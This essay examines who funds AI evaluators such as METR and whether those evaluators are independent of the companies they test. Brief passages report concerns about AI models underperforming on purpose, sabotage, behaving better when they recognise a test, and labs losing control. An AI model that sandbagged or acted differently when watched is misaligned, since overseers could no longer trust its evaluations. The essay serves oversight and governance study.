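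ChatGPT's release may have prompted their interest. The known donors to METR's predecessor were all concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, and both of the early mainstream commitments came within two years of the release. The explanations given for those commitments also suggest this. The companies behind the AI Safety Fund referred to significant advances in AI "over the past year", and The Audacious Project began its case for Canary with a surge in malicious phishing emails since late 2022.

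ChatGPT probably put AI on the agenda of most foundations, but attention to AI doesn't explain an interest in dangerous capabilities. Few of those foundations went on to fund tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen. Campos and Schiff list what alarmed people in the months after ChatGPT: leaked data, offensive content, misinformation, bias, cheating by students, and a chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. A foundation addressing those problems would more naturally have paid for work on privacy, fairness or education. Many did something of the kind, as the $500 million Humanity AI programme suggests. By June 2026 AI philanthropy had reached the personal finance press. *6 Ways Philanthropists Can Help Ensure AI Serves People, Not Just Profits* (Chu, 2026) advised wealthy readers to fund research, strengthen nonprofits and team up with other donors.

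### Endorsement by governments

The companies behind the AI Safety Fund described it as an important part of keeping a pledge they made at the White House in July 2023 to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. That pledge explains the companies' money better than it explains Packard's. The safety institutes can't have prompted the fund, because Britain and the United States launched them about a week after the companies announced it.

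By the time of the Canary award, the institutes were operating, and The Audacious Project cited government use of the partners' work among its reasons to expect Canary to succeed. It noted that Britain's institute already used METR's open-source software and that the partners' research had helped government bodies assess risks. This would have been useful to donors who were also hearing about coral and school meals, since few of them could have judged the software themselves, but how much it influenced them is unknown.

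Governments were also relying on work that existential-risk donors had helped pay for. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists among the foundation's successes Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills used in biology research. The foundation helped fund both, and national institutes adopted them. This official use may have reassured mainstream donors, in which case the earlier donors indirectly helped to bring them in, but its effect on later donors is a guess.

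### Evidence of biological and cyber risks

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving could cite considerable evidence that AI posed biological risks. Leading models had outperformed human experts on virology lab troubleshooting questions. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5 reached its internal "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. In a survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain tests. Within months, models had reached some of those capabilities.

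Canary's donors had none of this when they pledged in 2024, and they were paying to find out how serious the danger was. The Audacious Project described cyberattacks as a present problem, citing phishing, but biological and chemical weapons as something that "future AI systems" might make possible. It also argued that little was understood about how to manage the risks.

If evidence of misuse had been decisive, most of the money should have gone to organisations that study misuse. Canary fits fairly well, because RAND, which covers biological misuse, presumably received the larger share. Pew and Packard's support for METR fits less well, because METR has mostly studied what AI agents can do on their own, and in 2024 there was far less evidence of harm from autonomous agents than from phishing.

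Newer evidence may have influenced later gifts, but the most dramatic example, Claude Mythos Preview, came too late to explain why the Hewlett Foundation, the clearest case, first took an interest. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a member of Coefficient's staff, describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Hewlett announced its first exploratory grants in February, two months before Anthropic announced the model. It launched its $100 million initiative, which is partly about AI-enabled threats, three months after the model was announced. Less dramatic evidence could still have influenced Hewlett, but it has not yet led the foundation to fund evaluation.

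### The appeal of measurement

The Audacious Project compared AI with aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, industries that once had little oversight and now undergo independent evaluation. In its case for Canary, it promised to protect humanity and urged action "before it's too late", but never mentioned extinction. A donor can support independent tests of AI, just as they might support independent inspection of new aircraft, without believing that the technology might end the human race.

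Campos and Schiff give a further reason why this might appeal to an established foundation. They report that foundations and government agencies increasingly require applicants to supply:

- a logic model, which sets out how the money will lead to activities and the activities to results;
- a plan for evaluating the project;
- evidence of effectiveness, such as a randomised trial or a comparison of costs and benefits.

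The evidence for this comes from studies of fields such as health, education and international development, so it is only an indirect guide to what the same foundations ask of an AI project.

Most work on extreme AI risk would struggle to meet such requirements. Environmental groups can count species or measure carbon dioxide, but human extinction can happen only once, and if it never happens, nobody can tell which grant deserves the credit. Campos and Schiff illustrate the difficulty with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Years later, people still disagree about whether it did good or harm. Critics think it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so made the world more dangerous. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

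Evaluation projects fit more easily into a logic model than other AI safety work does. Canary's plan was to develop better tests and use them to produce findings for policymakers, with a target date of 2027. A foundation's board can check whether METR built the tests and whether AI companies let METR use them. The board would find it harder to learn whether the tests made anyone safer, and evaluation has no great advantage over other AI safety work in that respect.

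A plausible explanation is that measurement appealed to these donors, which fits how The Audacious Project presented Canary. But Campos and Schiff don't apply their account of foundations' requirements to evaluation, and Canary's anonymous donors have not stated their reasons.

### How METR describes its purpose

If donors were interested in measurement and public safety, METR might use milder language with them than with people who already worry about extinction. Its October 2024 announcement of the Canary award gives some support to this idea. METR said it tested AI systems for capabilities that "could threaten catastrophic harm to public safety and security", and that its work would help decision-makers understand the risks of each system. It named misuse and accidental harm as the dangers.

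In 2026 METR introduces itself as a nonprofit that studies leading AI agents to find out whether the companies building them are "on track to lose control". It explains that humanity could lose control of systems that are more capable than people and have conflicting goals. It still says that it publishes its research to help the public, governments and companies make informed decisions, but this statement is now the second sentence.

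METR seems more likely to have changed its message over time than to have tailored it to each audience. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) already discussed "catastrophic loss of control" in connection with GPT-5. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which asks for donations, proposed regular assessments of whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of this kind. The 2026 account appears on the same page as METR's thanks to Pew and Packard, so METR is evidently not hiding its concerns from them.

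Over the same period, METR, which had concentrated on what agents can do, also began studying whether they might act in ways nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. AI systems also became more capable. Earlier versions of METR's page listed finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes as something AI would probably do one day, but METR removed that example because AI can now do it.

The 2024 announcement also contained large claims about "transformative AI" and the need for humanity to be informed before building it. Still, it appeared when METR had just won over a collaborative best known for other causes, and it left out the possibility with which METR now begins its description of itself. METR may have chosen its words with those donors in mind. If so, such caution has since become less necessary, even with governments. The European AI Office now pays METR to help with methods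 of assessing loss of control.

### Recruitment, and Coefficient Giving's appeal

Existing funders had good reasons to want other donors to join them. Campos and Schiff warn that a movement with a few wealthy donors inherits those donors' risks. They cite Sam Bankman-Fried, a major effective altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the same month ChatGPT was released.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving made the fullest case for new funders. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which turns down some grants that Coefficient considers outstanding. Coefficient gave the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy, which a new donor could fund.

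A wider coalition would also help in ways that more money from Good Ventures could not. Coefficient argues that in policy work, a donor's identity affects how much influence a group has. A right-of-centre organisation benefits from funders known to be right of centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Independent funders can also make up for Coefficient's mistakes. Coefficient admits it was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and says it was glad another fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

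Many of its best grantees, Coefficient adds, want no single source to supply more than a minority of their income. This creates an implicit match. If a group lets Good Ventures provide at most a share s of its budget, each dollar from someone else makes room for

s / (1 − s)

dollars from Good Ventures. With a limit of one half, an outside dollar unlocks another dollar; with a limit of one third, it unlocks fifty cents. The unlocked money isn't new, however. Good Ventures would otherwise have given it to someone else, so the gain is only the difference between what the two grants would achieve.

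Coefficient concludes that it can usually direct outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures still makes, but it doesn't show how it reached that range. It notes that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, which it estimates is about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. But lower total spending on AI safety doesn't by itself mean that the next dollar spent there will do more good.

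Coefficient has an interest in the conclusion, since the article invites anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year to get in touch and offers to build them a portfolio of grants. A donor who accepts would diversify a grantee's income, but would do less to correct Coefficient's blind spots if Coefficient picked the grants. But Coefficient also recommends pooled funds run by others, including Longview.

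Its example of conservative groups is also open to question. In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy (as Coefficient was then called), answered critics on the Effective Altruism Forum in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He confirmed that Good Ventures didn't want to fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said his team had consistently found other donors for such work and lacked promising proposals. Unless the supply of proposals grew in the following year, a new donor would have found little to fund there.

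The argument about diversification is the most relevant one for evaluators, who need companies, governments and the public to trust their results. Having a range of donors helps with that. A commenter on the May 2026 post, who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why METR and Apollo, among others, could still use an extra $10 million. The post's author wouldn't discuss particular groups, but said that some were trying to diversify and that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".

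The dates partly count against recruitment as an explanation of who gives now, because Coefficient published its appeal two years after the AI Safety Fund and one year after Canary. It had been advising other donors before then, but the scale was disputed. In late 2024, one forum member claimed that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. lukeprog replied that this was untrue, especially of his own team. The critic conceded that the share might be substantially lower for AI governance, but put Good Ventures' giving through Open Philanthropy at around $600 million a year across all causes. A joint project that brought in $20 million a year from others would be very small compared with that total.

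Coefficient has since expanded this effort, from advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in October 2025 to advising "dozens" of funders by May 2026. It doesn't name them, so it's unclear whether any of the technology entrepreneurs on METR's list came through Coefficient. Coefficient seriously tried to recruit donors, mostly wealthy individuals, but nothing in the record connects that effort with Pew or Packard.

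There is better evidence that the AI companies succeeded in recruiting donors. Packard's first known pledge for this work was to the fund the companies had set up, in which Tallinn was also a partner. The companies said they expected further contributions from others.

### What holds foundations back

Foundations that want to fund this work need people who can judge it. Campos and Schiff observe that grantmakers with advanced machine-learning skills are hard to hire and keep, and that AI changes so fast that a breakthrough can make a line of research obsolete before a long grant runs out. That may unsettle a foundation used to funding a conservation programme for ten years.

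People who work on bias, privacy and other present harms of AI have often regarded talk of extinction as a distraction, and some severely criticised the 2023 pause letter for emphasising it. Campos and Schiff consider the two camps natural allies that have largely failed to work together. Foundations with a long record in civil rights or democracy probably know the people working on present harms better, which would make these foundations harder for evaluators to reach, though Packard, for example, supports both METR and Humanity AI.

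In June 2025 the head of an AI policy advocacy group made a harsher criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that AI safety grantmakers have almost no experience of traditional philanthropy and don't know its methods. Several of these grantmakers had declined to fund his group, which had just suspended operations for lack of money. He had looked up the staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Six staff members had worked at mainstream charities, one as a senior fundraiser, but he found nobody on the AI side who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

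His count relied on public profiles, and he invited corrections. It also left out people who work on other causes, such as a colleague at Longview who had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a century-old American foundation. So it was at least possible to hire people with that experience. Coefficient's hiring since then does little to answer the complaint. According to the May 2026 post, Coefficient's general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university.

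The charge that these funders don't know how grantmaking works is less convincing. The critic's model was a published rubric that awards points for specific achievements. He had used it for homelessness services, where federal law required it. His main evidence against the AI funders was a set of short rejection letters without scores. Such letters show little about the discussions that preceded them, and some of the funders do use numbers. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average clears a threshold, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders estimate the value of each extra dollar. The critic's strongest point was that applicants can't tell in advance what would earn a higher score, and that is true of both methods.

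Grantmakers gave the critic several answers. One said that no well-run fund has formal criteria, and the critic replied with examples of foundations that do. Another had once hoped to compare projects by how much each reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right. A third said that few qualified people want to make grants full time, and that a part-timer takes as long to vet as a full-time employee. The critic suggested hiring professionals from traditional foundations to examine budgets and targets, with part-time advisers for the technical questions. When others raised a similar idea in a later discussion, someone replied that knowledge of AI safety matters more when the job is to start new organisations.

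Traditional philanthropy is also less uniform than the critic's model implies. The Audacious Project's donors each decide individually after a series of talks. In both early cases, Canary and the AI Safety Fund, an intermediary from outside the five funders handled the grantmaking.

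## How have the evaluation organisations changed?

METR, once known as ARC Evals, began by testing what AI models could do. It still does this, but it now also reviews AI companies' reports on their own risks and publishes assessments of the companies. Other evaluators are making similar changes. A dozen organisations have joined the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets common rules for the work.

### From testing models to assessing companies

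METR first went beyond testing by helping to shape company policy. It developed a way for companies to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, so that a more capable model would require stronger protections. According to METR, many AI developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. METR still advises companies on such policies, so it sometimes assesses companies whose rules it helped to write.

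METR became more involved in the companies' affairs when it evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. A low score on a capability test means little if the model was underperforming on purpose, so METR used AI to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this and asked OpenAI to answer a new "assurance checklist". METR reported that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading, a reassurance no outsider could have got from the model alone.

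That autumn METR also began reviewing companies' own risk reports, looking for weaknesses in their arguments. For example, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Its main objection was that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests.

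METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A pre-release review, the kind Canary's partners had promised donors in 2024, could not have used that evidence.

In its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR told supporters that periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising for judging misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. METR still tests models before release, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. But some of the money donors gave for dangerous-capability evaluation now probably pays for work on whether a model would do harm and whether its developer would notice. The Audacious Project's awards are unrestricted, so METR could make this change without asking its donors to approve a new project.

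The work has since moved even closer to the companies. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and six of its employees began working in Anthropic's offices in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November METR published an assessment of Anthropic shortly before the company went public.

### A larger METR

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it ($4.1 million) on pay, according to its tax filing on ProPublica. The 11 paid employees and officers named in the filing earned between about $142,000 and $244,000 from METR. Six of them were also paid by a related organisation, presumably the Alignment Research Center, so they may have changed payrolls partway through the year. At an average of $200,000 each, $4.1 million would pay about 20 people for a full year.

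In November 2026 METR's website listed 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, as well as leadership and policy staff. If the estimate for 2024 is about right, its staff has grown by more than half in two years. No budget for 2025 or 2026 is public, but the $15 million METR sought for its three main lines of work in 2026 was nearly twice its total spending in 2024.

METR has hired some people for work that a small testing team might not have needed. According to the June 2026 progress report, donors' support and strong interest from candidates made a round of hiring possible. METR recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes, hired some of its infrastructure contractors full-time, and took on an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit.

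Security has become a bigger expense too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up substantial credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and invested more in security. By then it was handling confidential information from four leading AI companies.

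### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

The four companies had supplied that information for a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR published the results in May 2026 as the Frontier Risk Report. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on its agreements with the companies, says the report is more than 300 pages long.

The assessment covered the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR also used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks, along with public sources and incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It included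 some findings from a separate exercise, suggested by an Anthropic employee, in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report on that basis. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft and made small changes in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing an evaluation.

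The summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes other ways the companies could protect themselves. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. A company could also remove or anonymise any non-public detail about itself. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

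The report is harder to interpret because companies could withdraw silently. A company could have left after receiving a damning private report, and the public would have seen only the companies that stayed. Nobody outside the process can tell whether that happened. The right to withdraw may still have been sensible for a pilot, since some companies might not have joined without it.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It objected only to redactions that it considered fairly serious, and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Readers can't tell how much the need for good relations influenced such omissions, because any careful author might drop a claim that was both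 weak and beside the point. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry as a whole than about which company is the most careful.

METR stands by its conclusions and thinks later assessments should have clearer rules about what companies must disclose. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. One reader of the summary said that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, when companies had little to lose by refusing.

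### The AI Evaluator Forum and its letter

Evaluators have since tried to agree on terms together, mainly through the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI, founded the Forum and chairs it. The reference list of *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives eight founding members:

- Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio;
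- the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a group at Princeton University;
- the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs;
- the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

The Forum now has twelve members, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and Guidelight AI Standards, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Its stated aim is to improve the "rigor, credibility, and impact of independent AI evaluations". Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, doubts that its members are independent. He points out that many share funders and have staff who used to work for AI companies or effective altruist charities.

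In December 2025 the Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, which sets out the conditions an independent evaluation should meet. It covers the evaluator's independence, access to the system and disclosures, and comes with a checklist. For instance, a company must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write the standard, so evaluators largely wrote the rules they would follow. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions.

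The Forum's best-known document is an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It published the letter on September 18, 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The signatories wanted every frontier AI company to do this, on at least five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
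- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company can make redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy.
- Companies do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators can count on funding even after they publish them.
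- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work on risk.

METR's Frontier Risk Report would not have met the third condition, because the companies could remove any non-public information about themselves. The letter's demands therefore went well beyond what METR had obtained four months earlier.

More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and later more than 200, all as individuals. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, known for their warnings about catastrophe from advanced AI, and Joy Buolamwini and Rumman Chowdhury, better known for work on bias and other present harms. The two camps seem able to agree on rules for access and disclosure without settling which harms matter most, and that could make evaluation easier to support for foundations with roots in civil rights.

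### What a standard can do for a funder

A foundation may be unable to judge whether a tester got the best performance out of a model, but it can find out whether the tested company paid for the work or could block publication. A common standard turns such questions into a checklist that a foundation could require of every applicant and use to compare them. Funders would still need experts, but could consult them only about the tests themselves.

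AEF-1 was not designed to settle those technical questions, and a poor test could meet all its conditions. Other guidance helps with the technical questions. METR staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about their evaluations. So far it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. In July 2026 an international network that includes Britain's AI Security Institute completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice. UK AISI (2026) says the guidance is meant to support third-party evaluators.

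Miles Brundage, a former leader of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. The organisation is working on how to audit AI companies. Its founding framework defines four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These levels could help donors, since two evaluators might both call their work an audit after seeing very different amounts of evidence.

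In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains, however, that AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In AEF-1's 39 references, he also found no engagement with the large body of research on conflicts of interest. The questions he wants would be easy to add, and a funder could ask them separately in the meantime.

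The larger weakness is that evaluators report on their own compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and help fund them. Foundations could then rely on that body to judge which evaluators are competent, much as donors to the Audacious Project rely on Bridgespan to examine applicants' finances.

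The early adopters the Forum has cited so far, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, are all evaluators. Researchers have also begun to use the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) drew on it to analyse twelve evaluation projects, several of them African, although the standard fitted some imperfectly. If foundations made AEF-1 a condition of their grants, evaluators would have a stronger reason to follow it and to fix its gaps.

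### Charities, institutes, universities and companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small field of specialist private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, alongside a few government agencies. The private evaluators and their partners have several legal forms, which affect who can fund them and how.

Charities are the simplest choice for most foundations, many of which give only or mainly to registered charities. But charities can differ greatly in their ties to the companies they test. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, although its founder once wrote that it was open to them within limits. Transluce accepts them, and in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It received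 nothing directly from AI companies. Its rules allow it to charge developers for evaluations, but it had not carried out any paid evaluations by November 2026.

A policy institute such as RAND has a long-established reputation, experienced administrators and many other sources of income. It would survive the loss of any one AI grant, whereas METR might have to shrink. But donors to such an institute fund a small part of a large institution, and their money can be hard to trace, as with RAND's work for Canary.

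University groups publish openly and can apply for public research money, so their funding is often varied. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a study with ties to Stanford, acknowledges support from several American government research agencies, the long-established MacArthur Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, and Good Ventures, which funds work on existential risk. One of its contributors also holds a Microsoft fellowship. A university might find it harder to send a team into a company for months at short notice, since academics also have to teach and publish.

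Companies can raise capital from investors and sell their services. Booz Allen, a large technology and defence contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Goodfire, a venture-funded company, became one of OpenAI's outside assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The announcements he cites don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

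Some evaluators combine these sources of support. Apollo Research, for example, receives grants and also offers a product called Watcher on its website. Philanthropists probably have most influence over charities and university groups, because a company with paying clients can operate without their grants. A donor who wants independent evaluation still has to consider more than an evaluator's legal form, as the contrast between METR and Transluce shows.

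### Did money drive the changes?

New money made METR larger, and METR credits donors for its recent hires. It also needed donors to pay for the staff and legal work on the Frontier Risk Report, because it took no payment from the four companies in it.

The evidence that money changed METR's role is weaker. Research on AI models gave evaluators reasons to look inside companies, regardless of who funded them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that many risks depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally, whereas outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

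METR also chose its new direction before companies were publicly asking for it. In its November 2025 progress report, METR announced plans to assess whole companies and asked for money to do so. The company leaders' pledges to host evaluators came ten months later. METR said its GPT-5 evaluation had inspired the plan. Donors therefore appear to have funded a direction METR had already chosen, although the large Audacious grant may have made it easier for METR to be ambitious.

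Donors couldn't buy evaluators access to AI companies. Four companies had to agree to the Frontier Risk Report, and their interests shaped its terms. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, explains in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that they want outside assessors to confirm their safety claims, bring more independent methods, and supply expertise they may lack. All of these can improve safety, but none requires an evaluator to publish something the company would prefer to keep private.

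Demand for evaluators grew sharply in September 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to become the trusted evaluators when the White House wanted the industry to police itself. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading companies, a view that may help contractors such as Booz Allen. Meanwhile, California and dozens of countries are seeking mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

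Companies soon began to act on their promises. Anthropic had an arrangement with METR, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such promises might not achieve much if companies gave evaluators too little access or ignored their findings.

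Philanthropy seems to have mattered most before this surge, when it kept METR and others running long enough to develop their methods and gain experience with companies. Since September, demand from companies has had more effect on evaluators' daily work, and it takes up a lot of their time. The six METR employees at Anthropic equal nearly a fifth of the 32 technical and operations staff listed on METR's website, and METR has also promised work to OpenAI and planned a second Frontier Risk Report. GovAI's researchers recommend continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. Doing that at even four companies would probably require a much larger METR or several more organisations like it.

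## Are the evaluators independent of the companies they test?

An AI company can have influence over an outside evaluator without paying it. The evaluator's donors may own shares in the company. Its staff may have worked at the company, have friends there or want a job there. The company can also deny the evaluator future access. METR is the most useful case because it publishes its rules, tests several of the leading companies and has drawn the most detailed criticism.

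### METR's rules

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" people who work at frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" extend the ban to gifts that an employee makes through a fund that is legally the donor.

METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect. Bak-Coleman quotes the policy's test for deciding which conflicts matter. METR lists every potential conflict among the staff working on a risk assessment, along with what each person contributed, and asks whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" who read all of it would trust the assessment materially less.

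The test makes sense, because outsiders get little use from an evaluation they don't believe. But METR applies it to itself, so colleagues of the person concerned have to guess how an outsider would react. The wording Bak-Coleman quotes also covers only staff, so an assessment could pass even if METR's donors owned shares in the company.

METR's donation rule used to be looser. In a fundraising post, apparently from 2025, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep such gifts below half of its funding. The post gave these donations as an example of the "conflicting incentives" METR faced. Under the present rule, METR could not take the kind of money that made up 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025.

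As worded, the stricter rule stops a junior engineer at Anthropic from giving METR $100 but doesn't stop an outside investor with a large stake in Anthropic from giving millions.

### Payment and free use of models

Other evaluators have set different rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price for their work, and Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay one. It does not let payment depend on the result, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

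| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | Refuses it | May accept it, with disclosure | Generally asks for it |
| Donations from their employees | Refuses them | Accepts them and publishes the share | Published norms do not mention them |
| Staff with a financial interest in the company | Reduces the conflict where possible, discloses the rest | Excludes them if the interest is significant | Excludes them |
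| Free use of models | Accepts it | May accept it, with disclosure | Published norms do not mention it |

METR is the strictest of the three about money, but in the summary on its website it promises less than the other two do about staff with a financial interest.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes that METR takes nothing from the companies. METR accepts free tokens, the units of model use that the companies charge for and the main thing they sell. Gyges thinks the tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars. METR calls them "significant" but gives no figure.

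Whether the tokens amount to payment depends on what METR uses them for. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and free use for that purpose is like a factory letting in an inspector. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and according to elizabethbarnes, several companies provided free access even when METR wasn't evaluating their models. Free access beyond what testing requires is a subsidy. METR can't pay salaries with it, but would have to spend donors' money to replace it.

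METR can probably afford to buy the tokens for its own research at the normal price, which would largely remove this objection. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Some companies now pay evaluators openly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though the company has said that pooled or government funding would be better. METR therefore still stands out for refusing company money.

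### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Bak-Coleman's main argument is about less direct ties. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He imagines the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity named "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators named "Cleaner Futures". Most people would not consider those evaluators independent just because their money came through a charity. He is asking whether the public could reasonably trust such an arrangement, so he doesn't need to show that anyone gave improper instructions.

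The first part of his account is easy to confirm for METR. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn's fund offered METR up to $2.2 million for 2026, and Schmidt Sciences is on METR's list of supporters. Moskovitz's money reaches evaluators mainly through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Early investors in Anthropic therefore appear among both the existential-risk donors and the technology foundations, though the 2021 announcement doesn't show what stake any of the three holds today.

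Good Ventures' present stake is more uncertain. Bass (2026), a critic posting on X, claims that it grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The post is a poor source, since Bass also writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which METR's funding rules contradict. A stake of that size is at least plausible for an early investor, because it would be less than 1% of a company that Gyges describes as a trillion-dollar business.

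If the figure is roughly right, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Good Ventures $77 million, more than METR raised from all its donors in those six months. Good Ventures would then have far more at stake in Anthropic's reputation than in any grant to an evaluator.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That reply has some force, because donors no longer get richer when shares they have given away rise. But the charity still benefits, as do groups hoping for its grants. Stan makes a similar point about the whole field. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Part of the budget for examining AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' value.

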